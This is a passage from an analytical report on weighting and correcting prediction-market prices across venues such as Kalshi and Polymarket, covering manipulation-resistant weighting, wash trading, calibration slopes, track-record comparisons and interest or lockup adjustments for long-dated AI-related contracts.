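Bellwether takes that defence from *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014). The paper is about financial benchmarks such as LIBOR, a bank-reported interest rate that determined payments on trillions of dollars of contracts. Some banks reported false rates to profit from those contracts. Duffie and Dworczak studied how much weight a benchmark should give to each trade when some traders want to distort it.

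Let f(s) be the weight on a trade of s contracts. A trader who would gain R dollars from each one-dollar rise in the benchmark buys s contracts at a price that is z dollars too high. The benchmark rises by f(s) × z, so the trader gains R × f(s) × z. Overpaying costs γ × s × z, where γ is the cost per contract of each dollar of distortion. Manipulation pays when

R × f(s) > γ × s.

Small trades must have very little weight because they are a cheap way to influence the benchmark. But the weight shouldn't keep growing in proportion to trade size, because people with the most to gain would make the largest trades. A weight that levels off limits their influence.

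A weight that levels off creates a new problem, because a trader can split one large order into several small ones and get more total weight. If the benchmark's operator can't detect or prevent this, the best weight in the model is proportional to size, which makes the benchmark a volume-weighted average. Duffie and Dworczak calculated the effect in an example with ten traders:

| Weight on each trade | Chance that a trader manipulates | Average squared error |
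|---|---|---|
| Best shape if traders can't split orders | 28% | 0.142 |
| Proportional to size up to a cap | 24% | 0.149 |
| Proportional to size | 7% | 0.19 |

Volume weighting reduced manipulation by three quarters but increased the benchmark's error by about a third, because it gave too little weight to small, honest trades and too much to the remaining manipulated ones. According to the abstract of the published version of *Robust Benchmark Design*, the designs' relative advantages depend on the market.

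In the model, every trade is also an equally noisy signal of one true value, whatever its size. Without manipulation, the best benchmark would therefore weight all trades equally, so the model's only reason to weight by volume is to deter manipulation. An analyst computing a private estimate has less reason to worry about manipulation, since nobody profits by distorting a figure they don't know about. The risk is greater when money depends on the result. Hernando-Veciana describes a trader who used $10 million to inflate the price of a token on the platform Mango Markets, then used the token as collateral to borrow and withdraw more than $116 million.

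Another assumption is that trading at a false price costs the manipulator money. This fails if people can trade with themselves. If the best bid is 20 cents and the best ask is 60, one person with two accounts can sell to themselves at 59 cents. The trade counts toward the volume-weighted average and costs them almost nothing except fees.

Models also reach different conclusions. Jarrow and Li (2022) studied a large trader who deals in both an asset and contracts that depend on its price. In their model, a volume-weighted index encourages manipulation and an equally weighted one discourages it, partly because the trader's own trades change the volume weights.

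The same thing can happen with two venues. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade on venue A at 30 cents and 10,000 on venue B at 40, so the pooled price is 35. A manipulator then buys 10,000 contracts on B at 45 cents. The pooled price rises to 38.3, because the purchase raises B's average and gives B two thirds of the weight. A simple average of the two venues' volume-weighted prices would have risen only to 36.3. Weighting by volume within each venue and using fixed weights between venues may be safer than pooling all trades.

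### What reported volume counts

Some of a venue's volume may be fake. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. According to *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026), Sirolly and colleagues found that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looked like wash trading. Qin and Yang searched for loops in which contracts passed between accounts and came back, and found that the median share of such trades was zero in every category of market. The results may be compatible, because the median can be zero even if a minority of markets have many fake trades. Qin and Yang caution that nobody has checked their method against confirmed cases.

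If a quarter of the 40,000 Polymarket contracts in Bellwether's example were fake, removing them would lower the composite only from 55.4 to 54.7 cents. If wash traders had concentrated on this contract and 80 percent of its volume were fake, removing that volume would lower the composite to 49.2 cents. The venue's average rate of fake trading is therefore not much help in adjusting a single contract's volume.

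Trading records can also exaggerate volume without any deception. Polymarket's records from November 2022 to April 2026 add up to $60.9 billion. Qin and Yang removed the records that listed the platform's own routing accounts as the trader and were left with $28.6 billion. An analyst who compared the larger figure with another venue's true volume would give Polymarket about twice the weight it should have. A similar error occurs if one venue reports contracts and another reports dollars paid. At 5 cents each, 10,000 contracts cost $500.

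One trader can also inflate volume, since buying and reselling 1,000 contracts 20 times adds 40,000 contracts to the total. Volume also reflects the opinions of fewer people than the number of accounts suggests. Qin and Yang found that 1 percent of the accounts that post offers on Polymarket produced 84 percent of the volume on that side of trades.

Fees and rewards also affect liquidity. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, notes that Kalshi runs a market-maker program and a liquidity-reward program. Such payments can make an order book look deeper without adding information, and Dalen expects forecasts to improve less than trading costs do.

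Fees can instead make a venue look less liquid. Polymarket introduced trading fees in stages between January and March 2026. Qin and Yang estimate that trading costs, measured as an effective spread, rose by about 0.8 cents in their main sample, compared with a median of 0.7 cents in 2025. They treat the estimate as a rough guide. Still, an analyst who weighted venues by spread would have given Polymarket less weight because its fees changed.

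### Choosing a measure and a scale

Suppose a contract trades at 30 cents on venue A and 40 cents on venue B. The table shows how the combined price depends on which measure of trading the analyst uses as a weight, and on what scale.

| Measure | Venue A | Venue B | Proportional weights | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume | $9,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 34.6 |
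| Last week's volume | $60,000 | $40,000 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Open positions (contracts) | 800,000 | 200,000 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Cost of a 5-cent move | $2,000 | $8,000 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 35.4 |

With proportional weights, the choice of measure moves the estimate by 7 cents. Total volume is the weakest measure because it includes trades based on opinions people held months ago. Recent volume is more current, but one busy afternoon can distort it. Open positions show how much money is still at stake, and faking them for long is expensive because it ties up capital. But they include people who bought a year ago and forgot, and people who own both YES and NO and have no opinion.

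Depth is the best of the four measures for weighting because it directly measures a market's current resistance to manipulation. But it can disappear quickly. Zang and colleagues report that people who post offers in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin markets cut their depth sharply when the result is still too close to call near the end. Depth could also fall shortly before an expected model release, so an analyst should measure it several times over a few days.

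Weighting by the logarithm of volume gives 34.6 cents, almost the same as the 35 cents from equal weights. The result also depends on the units, which is a serious defect. In millions of dollars, the total volumes are 9 and 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so venue B gets no weight and the estimate drops to 30 cents. Square roots give the same weights in any units.

There is a good argument for favouring large venues less than weights proportional to volume do. More trading reduces noise but not a venue's lasting errors, such as those from the shared habits of its users. Suppose every venue has a lasting error of about 3 points, and a small venue also has trading noise of about 4 points. The small venue's average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. If a venue with nine times the volume has a ninth of the squared noise, its average squared error is 9 + 1.8 = 10.8. If the two venues' errors are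 independent, weighting by the inverse of the squared error gives the large venue 70 percent of the weight. With 100 times the volume, it would get 73 percent, while proportional weights would give it 99 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a cap is reasonable. An analyst could start with equal weights, drop any venue with almost no offers, use the square root of depth for the rest, and give no venue more than about 75 percent. In the example, this gives 36.7 cents. The square root is a convenient compromise that neither Hernando-Veciana nor Duffie and Dworczak derive. Applying it to each trade instead of to a venue's total would be a mistake, because 100 trades of one contract would get ten times the weight of one trade of 100 contracts.

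### Which venue moves first

Trading data can also show which venue reacts to news first, a property that economists call price leadership. One way to measure it is to see how far each venue's price moves to close a gap between them. Suppose A is at 30 cents and B is at 34, and in the past A has typically closed a quarter of such gaps and B three quarters. The prices will probably meet at 31 cents. A's share of the leadership is the share of the gap that B closes, 75 percent, and weighting the two prices by leadership also gives 31.

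*Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* summarizes a comparison of this kind by Ng and colleagues. Polymarket led around the 2024 US presidential election, and in politics and entertainment generally. Kalshi led in sports, and when it was relatively more active. These results don't show which venue leads on AI questions. The effect of activity suggests that the lead can change from week to week, so a fixed extra weight for either venue would be hard to defend.

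Leadership weights also predict the price on which the two venues will converge, which isn't the same as the probability of the event. The leading venue may be the first to overreact. If the gap doesn't close, there is no shared price to predict. *The Extent of Price Misalignment* documented many price gaps between venues in the months before a US presidential election, including in highly liquid markets.

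Price leadership is most useful for deciding which price is out of date. Suppose a laboratory announces a delay at noon. By two o'clock, venue A has had 500 trades at around 20 cents, while venue B still shows 35 cents from a trade that morning. If B's offers haven't changed since noon, the analyst should use A's price alone and include B again once its traders have responded to the news.

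## Resolved questions: what venues' track records can show

An analyst can learn from trading data how hard a price is to move, but needs outcomes to judge whether it was accurate. With enough resolved questions, the analyst could measure and correct each venue's systematic errors, then give more weight to the venue that is still more accurate. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of resolved contracts, but few concern AI.

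In August 2026, Kalshi gave a candidate named Hong a 95 percent chance in a Wisconsin election, and Hong lost. When critics questioned the market's accuracy, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that the price had left the underdog about a one-in-20 chance (Fortune, 2026). He was right that one upset can't show that a venue is badly calibrated, but it is some evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose a second venue had put Hong at 80 percent. The defeat is four times as likely if 80 percent was correct as if 95 percent was, so an analyst who had found both figures equally plausible should now favour 80 percent by 4 to 1. A win for Hong would have favoured Kalshi's figure by only 1.2 to 1.

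### Four venues in the 2024 US election

*Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion in the 2024 Presidential Election* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) covers more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign on Kalshi, Polymarket, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running exchange at the University of Iowa. On the eve of the election, 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket.

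"Better than chance" most naturally means that the price was on the right side of 50 cents, but DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that the researchers used Brier scores and log loss, which penalizes a venue according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the percentages do count prices on the right side of 50 cents, they depend heavily on what each venue lists. Suppose two perfectly calibrated venues each list 100 contracts, one at 93 cents and the other at 67 cents. The first will be on the right side 93 times and the second 67 times.

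The venues listed different kinds of contracts. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered niche ones, such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), by a Vanderbilt colleague of Clinton and Huang, the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket was no longer significant once the two researchers accounted for the type of market, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

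Jack Such, who leads media relations for Kalshi, told DL News that calibration is the true way to measure accuracy and that Kalshi is almost perfect by that standard. His objection to counting correct predictions is valid, but calibration alone can't show which venue's prices are more informative.

The ranking has another problem, which neither side of this dispute raised. All 2,500 markets were about one campaign. Trump won all seven swing states, so a venue whose prices leaned slightly toward him was right about all seven for the same reason.

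Clinton replied that the paper wasn't really about accuracy. He stressed its finding that venues priced similar contracts differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. On 58 percent of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise on one day tended to reverse the next. These findings are more useful to an analyst than the ranking. If daily moves on different venues are largely unrelated, much of each move is noise, and averaging across venues removes some of it. Averaging each venue's price over several days removes more, as long as there has been no news.

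Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms in the same election and estimated where lasting price changes began. Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85 percent of them. Polymarket had the lowest accuracy in Clinton and Huang's comparison, so a venue can lead the others in price changes and still rank last on correct predictions.

### Calibration slopes

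An analyst can correct a venue that errs in a regular way. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for such errors in 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted the line

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

The number b is the calibration slope. If a is zero, the formula raises the odds implied by the price to the power b, which is the same as extremizing. A slope of 1 means prices need no stretching. With a slope above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and long shots win less often. With a slope below 1, prices are too extreme.

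Averaged over Kalshi's subjects and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 more than a month before a contract closes. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 2.33. Raising those odds to the power 1.32 gives 3.06, or a probability of about 75 percent.

Slopes differ widely between subjects. The table gives the slopes for several subjects, along with the probability that a 70-cent price on Kalshi implies when a = 0.

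| Subject | Kalshi, 2 to 7 days before closing | Kalshi, over a month before | 70 cents on Kalshi, over a month before | Polymarket, over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.83 | 1.73 | 81% | 1.08 |
| Sports | 1.04 | 1.74 | 81% | 1.34 |
| Crypto | 1.12 | 1.36 | 76% | 1.07 |
| Finance | 1.07 | 1.20 | 73% | not estimated |
| Weather | 1.20 | 1.37 | 76% | not estimated |
| Entertainment | 1.07 | 0.96 | 69% | not estimated |

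The same price can therefore imply different probabilities on two venues. Suppose a political contract with more than a month to run trades at 60 cents on Kalshi and 65 on Polymarket. Applying each venue's slope gives 67 and 66 percent, so the venues would nearly agree. But the slopes are unstable. Polymarket's slope for politics is 1.08 beyond a month and 1.67 between a week and a month, and a slope of 1.67 would turn the 65-cent price into 74 percent.

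The slope can also mislead if a isn't zero. For crypto contracts on Kalshi, the average size of a was about 0.4, enough to turn a 50-cent price into a probability of 60 or 40 percent, depending on the sign of a. For politics, a averaged close to zero but varied from group to group.

Contracts that trade a month before closing also differ from those that open and close within a day, so slopes could rise because the contracts are different rather than because traders price them differently. Le checked this with 2,859 contracts that traded at every stage, from over a month before closing to the last day. Political slopes exceeded 1 at every stage, with 1.34 in the last day and 1.63 beyond a month, and sports slopes rose from 0.89 to 1.37. Results for crypto and weather were erratic. Some of the long-horizon effect may come from the cost of locking up money, so an analyst who corrects for that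 separately should not also apply the full slope.

**Trade size.** On Kalshi's political contracts, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. At those slopes, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 73 percent for the small trades and 81 percent for the large ones. The gap in slope remained when Le clustered contracts by event, but its margin of error was wide, from 0.12 to 1.80. The gap on Polymarket was smaller and could have been chance, and none of Kalshi's other subjects showed a reliable one. This is evidence against volume-weighted averages, at least for Kalshi politics, where larger trades were at less accurate prices. A few large trades can dominate such an average, since trades of more than 10,000 contracts made up 0.15 percent of all Kalshi trades but about 15 percent of the volume.

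**AI questions.** None of these slopes is for AI or technology. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into the six subjects in the table. On Polymarket, technology launches went into "Other", which makes up 42.5 percent of the markets and also includes celebrity events and memes. Borrowing a slope from another subject is risky, because Le's predictions of one subject's slopes from the others were poor. For an AI contract with more than a month to run, the slopes in the table would turn a 70-cent Kalshi price into a probability anywhere from 69 to 81 percent. An analyst who has no record of resolved AI questions could calculate the estimate with slopes of 1 and 1.32, and see whether the difference between 70 and 75 percent matters.

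### Favourites and long shots on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, measured the same kind of distortion in a different way. They collected 156,986 daily prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025, using up to ten days of prices before each contract closed. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of volume or a final spread above 20 cents.

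Long shots were overpriced. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60 percent of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The errors in probability were small even though the percentage losses were large. A 5-cent contract that wins 3 percent of the time loses 40 percent of the buyer's money on average, but its price overstates the probability by only 2 percentage points.

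The researchers also fitted a straight line to the difference between outcome and price. By that fit, a YES contract priced at P cents won P − 1.736 + 0.034 × P percent of the time, which is 3.4 percent at 5 cents, about 50 percent at 50 cents, and 96.5 percent at 95 cents. The pattern appeared in both heavily and lightly traded contracts. The researchers' explanation is that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities, and that people who accept other traders' offers have more extreme opinions than those who post them. People accepting offers lost 31 percent on the average contract, while those posting them lost 10 percent.

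Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias is weakening, because the coefficient on price fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in early 2025. It had also been low in 2022, at 0.023, before it rose again. And a smaller coefficient doesn't mean that cheap contracts had become better priced, as the fitted win rates show:

| YES price | All years | 2024 | January to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
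| 5 cents | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 50 cents | 50.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| 95 cents | 96.5% | 97.8% | 95.1% |

In 2025, YES contracts on likely events stopped being underpriced, but those on unlikely events were as overpriced as before. A downward correction of one or two points is therefore still reasonable for AI contracts that trade at a few cents. However, the data had no technology category, so they don't show whether AI contracts follow the same pattern.

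The two Kalshi studies disagree about politics. Le's slope turns a political price of 70 cents a few days before closing into about 83 percent, while the line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to political contracts leaves it at just under 70. Two choices probably explain much of the gap. Le's slopes for whole subjects weight each price by the number of contracts traded, so a few very large markets, such as those on the 2024 election, count the most. Bürgi and colleagues count each contract equally on each day. Le also dropped prices below 5 and above 95 cents, which strongly affect the fit of a straight line. Equal weighting is closer to what an analyst needs when estimating the probability of one ordinary contract, so the analyst should check that Le's slope of 1.83 holds for contracts of similar size before applying it.

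### Comparing venues on the same questions

A venue that forecasts better can still have a worse overall Brier score if more of its questions are hard. Suppose venue A scores 0.04 on easy questions and 0.22 on hard ones, and venue B scores 0.05 and 0.24. Lower is better, so A is better on both kinds. But if 80 percent of A's questions are hard and 80 percent of B's are easy, A's overall score is 0.184 and B's is 0.088.

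Venues choose their questions for reasons that have little to do with forecasting, such as demand and regulation. About 90 percent of Kalshi's volume is on sports, and over 80 percent of Polymarket's is on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* suggests that US regulators tolerated sports bets but disliked bets on wars, which left war bets to Polymarket while it operated offshore. Some venues also use programs to generate dozens of nearly identical contracts a day.

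wasabipesto, in *Calibration City*, a project description by the pseudonymous developer of a site that tracks prediction-market accuracy, reports an attempt to remove this problem by linking equivalent questions on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. With 931 linked markets, no venue was a clear winner. Kalshi led by a few percent, Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did best on scientific topics. That last result might seem a reason to favour Metaculus on AI. But if four venues were equally good, each would still come first in about a quarter of the categories by luck. One of the project's donors, Ryan Kidd, also worried that long-horizon AI questions may not behave like the short questions that have already closed.

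Long-dated questions can also bias a track record. A contract on whether something will happen by the end of 2030 can resolve YES at any time, but it can resolve NO only after the deadline. Suppose 100 such contracts each cost 30 cents, and 12 of the events have happened by 2026. Only those 12 contracts have resolved, all of them YES, so an analyst who looks only at resolved contracts would conclude that contracts priced at 30 cents always pay out. The record should include every contract whose deadline has passed and no others. The forum post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that, a few days after creation, Manifold markets that take a year to resolve carry almost no information.

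Comparisons by the venues themselves need extra care. *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. It compared those forecasts with Polymarket's prices on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159. Comparing the two on the same questions was the right method, but a meeting that both sides forecast every day for two months yields 60 scores and only one outcome, so the number of meetings matters much more than the number of days.

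Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market, reports that it is essentially level with Polymarket and Kalshi on both Brier score and calibration. It also reports that betting on the status quo did worse than chance on its yes/no questions, which suggests that those questions are unusually contested. Similar scores don't show how Hypermind and the two exchanges would do on each other's questions.

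### How many shared questions a ranking needs

Suppose two venues answer the same questions, and the analyst calculates the difference between their Brier scores on each one. The average difference has a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions, n. A test at the usual 5 percent significance level requires the average to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80 percent chance of passing that test, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further away, or 2.8 in total. If the true difference is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1, then

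n = (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 28² = 784.

These figures are for a large gap in quality. Suppose venue A prices every question at 55 percent, which is the true probability, and venue B prices every question at 45 percent. A's score is better by 0.1 when the event happens, and B's is better by 0.1 when it doesn't. The event happens 55 percent of the time, so A's average advantage is only 0.01, and it takes 784 questions to show that A is better. If B were only 3 points off, the average advantage would be 0.0009, the standard deviation about 0.03, and the number of questions needed about 8,700.

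The calculation assumes independent questions, but AI questions are often linked. A single release may affect contracts on which laboratory leads a ranking in December, when that laboratory's next model comes out and whether any model passes a benchmark. If questions come in groups of five and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the number of questions needed triples from 784 to 2,352. The effect can be far larger. When Le grouped trades by event, standard errors were about 50 times what they would be for independent trades, so millions of trades provided only as much information as an independent sample 2,500 times smaller.

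### Shrinking weights towards equality

An analyst with 100 shared questions doesn't have to choose between trusting the estimated weights and throwing the record away. Shrinkage moves the estimate towards a default, and moves it further when the data are weaker. For two venues, the default is a half each:

final weight = 1/2 + k × (estimated weight − 1/2),

where k = t² / (t² + s²). Here t is how far the best weight typically lies from a half, which the analyst must judge, and s is the typical error of the estimated weight.

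If two venues always differ by 10 points on questions near 50 percent, the typical error s in the theory section's optimal-weight formula is about 5 divided by the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the price is 30 cents on venue 1 and 40 cents on venue 2, and the record suggests a weight of 0.90 for venue 1. A reasonable guess for t is 0.15, since the experiments on incentives supported tilts of around 60/40.

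| Shared questions | Typical error of the estimate (s) | Share of the tilt kept (k) | Final weight on venue 1 | Combined price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 2% | 0.51 | 34.9 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 8% | 0.53 | 34.7 |
| 784 | 0.18 | 41% | 0.67 | 33.3 |
| 3,136 | 0.09 | 74% | 0.80 | 32.0 |

Using the estimated weight directly would give 31 cents in every row. With 100 questions, the record moves the combined price only 0.3 cents from the plain average of 35 cents. An analyst who thinks venues differ more and sets t at 0.30 would still get a weight of 0.61 and a price of 33.9 cents.

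Le's study applies shrinkage to real data, though to calibration slopes instead of weights. In the raw estimates, politics raised the slope by 0.156 relative to the average subject. After Le allowed for the uncertainty in each estimate, the figure fell to 0.107. Roughly half of the variation in slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes was estimation noise. The effect for politics remained clearly above zero, with a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.062 and 0.152.

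A track record from other subjects adds more error to s, because the best weight for AI may be different. Suppose the 784 questions in the table were about politics and sports, and the best weight for AI typically differs from the best weight for those subjects by 0.2. The typical error then rises from 0.18 to 0.27, the share of the tilt that is kept falls from 41 to 24 percent, and venue 1's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.60. The combined price is about 34 cents, one cent below the plain average.

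## Correcting long-dated prices for interest and lockup

Long-dated contracts take years to produce a track record, but an analyst can estimate one distortion in their prices from interest rates alone. Money in a contract that pays out in 2028 can't earn a return elsewhere until then. Informed traders would give up more in returns than they would gain by correcting a small mispricing, so a long-dated price can stay several points away from what they believe.

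### The no-trade range

Let YES cost Y dollars, and let R be the lockup cost, which is the return a trader gives up over the whole lockup after subtracting any interest the venue pays. A risk-neutral trader who puts the probability at q expects q dollars back from each YES contract. The Y dollars would otherwise have grown to Y(1 + R), so buying YES makes sense only if

q > Y(1 + R).

NO costs 1 − Y and pays 1 − q on average. Buying it makes sense only if 1 − q is greater than (1 − Y)(1 + R), which rearranges to

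q < Y − R(1 − Y).

A trader whose belief is between these two limits has no reason to trade. Page and Clemen (2013) derived this range in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* by adding a payout delay to Manski's model of a market where risk-neutral traders have fixed budgets.

Suppose YES trades at 20 cents, the contract pays out in two years, and traders could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, so R, the return they give up over the two years, is about 0.08. Buying YES makes sense for traders who put the probability above 0.20 × 1.08, or 21.6 percent, and buying NO makes sense for those who put it below 0.20 − 0.08 × 0.80, or 13.6 percent. A price of 20 cents is therefore compatible with informed traders believing anything from 13.6 to 21.6 percent, a range centred on 17.6 percent.

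The range is always R wide, but it is centred on the price only when the price is 50 cents. Here it extends 6.4 points below the price and only 1.6 above it, because a NO contract ties up four times as much money as a YES contract. The centre differs from the price by R × (0.5 − Y), so the correction is never more than half of R.

The centre, 17.6 percent, is a reasonable single estimate because a trader who believes it would lose the same amount on either side, 4 cents per contract, compared with investing the money elsewhere. A model of traders with log utility gives a similar answer. If they have equal wealth and their beliefs are spread evenly over a band 20 points wide, a price of 20 cents implies an average belief of about 18.1 percent, rather than the 20 percent it would imply with no lockup cost.

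In Page and Clemen's model, the direction of the error depends on how beliefs are spread. If they are spread evenly and the price is 20 cents, a lockup cost makes four times as many NO buyers as YES buyers drop out. But each YES buyer's budget buys four times as many contracts as a NO buyer's, so both sides lose equal demand and the price doesn't move. The price rises only if more traders have beliefs just below it than just above it, which is the usual case when beliefs cluster around a low value. Page and Clemen simulated markets of 10,000 traders, some risk-neutral and some with log utility, and lockup costs of 10 and 20 percent always moved prices towards 50 cents.

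### Why dividing by a discount factor goes the wrong way

A dollar due in two years is worth 1/1.08 dollars today, or 92.6 cents. Dividing the YES price by 0.926 to undo this discount raises 20 cents to 21.6 percent, although the range above suggests that the price is more likely too high than too low. Dividing the NO price by 0.926 raises 80 cents to 86.4 percent, which leaves 13.6 percent for the event. These two estimates for the event are the ends of the no-trade range, and they can't both be right because the adjusted YES and NO prices add up to 108 percent.

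The method fails because anyone who owns both a YES and a NO can usually exchange them for a dollar at once, so their prices add up to about a dollar however distant the deadline is. If an event has a 20 percent chance and both contracts sold at the full discount, YES would cost 18.5 cents and NO 74.1. A trader could buy the pair for 92.6 cents and immediately redeem it for a dollar. Traders would keep doing this until the two prices had risen by a total of 7.4 cents. If nobody will pay more than 74.1 cents for NO, the whole increase goes to YES, which then costs 25.9 cents.

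*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) models a price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor. This is a good approximation for a contract that is almost certain to pay, because nearly all of the money is on that side. For a low-priced YES contract, an analyst should apply the formula to the NO price and subtract the result from 1. This gives the full correction, which moves the estimate to the low end of the range rather than to its centre.

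In a deadline contract such as "by the end of 2028", YES pays as soon as the event happens, but NO pays only after the deadline. If the event would typically happen halfway through the two years, a YES buyer could reinvest a winning payout for a year, which lowers the upper limit in the example from 21.6 to 20.8 percent. The lower limit stays at 13.6 percent.

### Holding interest

The two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, have started to pay interest on open positions. R. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, dates the change to October 2024 for Kalshi and September 2025 for Polymarket. In February 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25 percent a year and Polymarket 4 percent. Gebele and Matthes add that Polymarket pays its rate only on selected long-dated markets, while Kalshi also pays interest on cash balances and can change its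 rate. An analyst therefore has to look up the rate on the day and, for Polymarket, whether the contract earns interest.

If a trader can earn 4 percent elsewhere and the venue pays 3.25 percent, the trader gives up 0.75 percent a year, so R over two years is about 0.015. The table shows the no-trade range with and without the venue's interest.

| YES price (cents) | No interest, R = 0.08 | Centre | Interest of 3.25 percent, R = 0.015 | Centre |
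|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 5.4% | – | 3.6 to 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 2.8 to 10.8% | 6.8% | 8.7 to 10.2% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 13.6 to 21.6% | 17.6% | 18.8 to 20.3% | 19.6% |
| 50 | 46.0 to 54.0% | 50.0% | 49.3 to 50.8% | 50.0% |
| 80 | 78.4 to 86.4% | 82.4% | 79.7 to 81.2% | 80.5% |

The row for 5 cents has no centre in the case without interest because the lower limit is below zero. Even someone certain that the event won't happen would earn more by investing the 95 cents elsewhere than by buying NO. The same is true at every price below R/(1 + R), which is 7.4 cents here, so a price that low can't be used to distinguish an unlikely event from an impossible one.

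Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a blog post on Kalshi's announcement, gives an example with a high-priced contract. Suppose someone knows for certain that electric vehicles will have more than 20 percent of the market in 2030, and the contract on this costs 89 cents. The contract will pay a dollar in five years, but 89 cents in government bonds at 4 percent would grow to more than $1.08. Unless the venue pays interest, that person would earn more from the bonds, despite being certain of the outcome.

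Holding interest is not quite as good as interest on a bond because, as Maresca points out, the venue calculates it on the position's current value. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price drop to 25 earns interest on $250 instead of $500. Interest at the bank rate may also be too little for some traders. The betting exchange Intrade paid it on balances above $20,000, and Page and Clemen still found distorted prices there. They suggest that good traders compare a long contract with the other trades they could make. Someone who expects to make 2 percent on each short-term trade could make more than 10 percent in five trades with the same money.

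Paying interest on some contracts might make the prices of others less accurate. Gebele and Matthes note that a trader who holds both YES and NO in an eligible Polymarket market earns 4 percent with little risk. Traders may therefore demand a bigger discount before buying contracts that pay no interest. The researchers didn't see a clear effect of this kind in their data.

Users of forecasting sites tie up no money, so their forecasts need no correction for interest or lockup. Traders on play-money markets tie up a limited balance that they could use on other questions, so long-dated prices there are probably distorted too, but there is no interest rate for calculating by how much.

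### Conversion between linked contracts

Contracts on mutually exclusive outcomes can have a much smaller lockup cost, because some venues return part of the money early. Suppose Polymarket lists contracts on which of three laboratories, A, B or C, will have the top-ranked model in December. A trader who buys NO on A and NO on B will receive $2 if C wins and $1 otherwise. Since the trader is certain to receive at least $1, Polymarket lets them convert the pair into $1 now and one YES contract on C. If the two NO contracts cost $0.97 each, conversion leaves $0.94 tied up instead of $1.94.

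In general, NO contracts on m of the outcomes convert into m − 1 dollars and one YES contract on each of the remaining outcomes. The lockup cost of a single dollar is then shared among m contracts. Gebele and Matthes derive the average price of a NO contract when all m outcomes have been nearly ruled out:

average NO price = 1 − (1 − D)/m,

where D is the discount factor. With D = 0.926, a NO contract that can't be converted would sell for 92.6 cents at the full discount. In an event with three outcomes, where m is at most 2, the price is 96.3 cents, and in an event with eight it is 98.9. An outcome that traders have written off could therefore still cost 7.4 cents on its own but only 1.1 cents in a list of eight. A 1 percent conversion fee would raise the last figure to about 2 cents.

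On Polymarket, near-certain contracts in linked events were closer to a dollar than those in other markets at most distances from the deadline, and contracts in events with six to eight outcomes were closer than those in events with three to five. An analyst can therefore leave most prices in a linked list of laboratories or valuation brackets uncorrected, apart from rescaling them to sum to 100 percent. Conversion requires that only one outcome can win, so it doesn't help with a series of deadlines such as "by the end of 2027" and "by the end of 2028". Many long-dated AI questions take that form.

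### Historical prices from Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their model on 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between August 2002 and February 2007. The markets stayed open for 205 days on average. They drew only ten trades at a time from each group of related markets so that a few presidential contracts would not dominate the result.

Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 percent of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 percent of the time. Political contracts were further off, at 10.9 and 92.8 percent. Calibration was also significantly worse for contracts further from expiry, which is what the model predicts.

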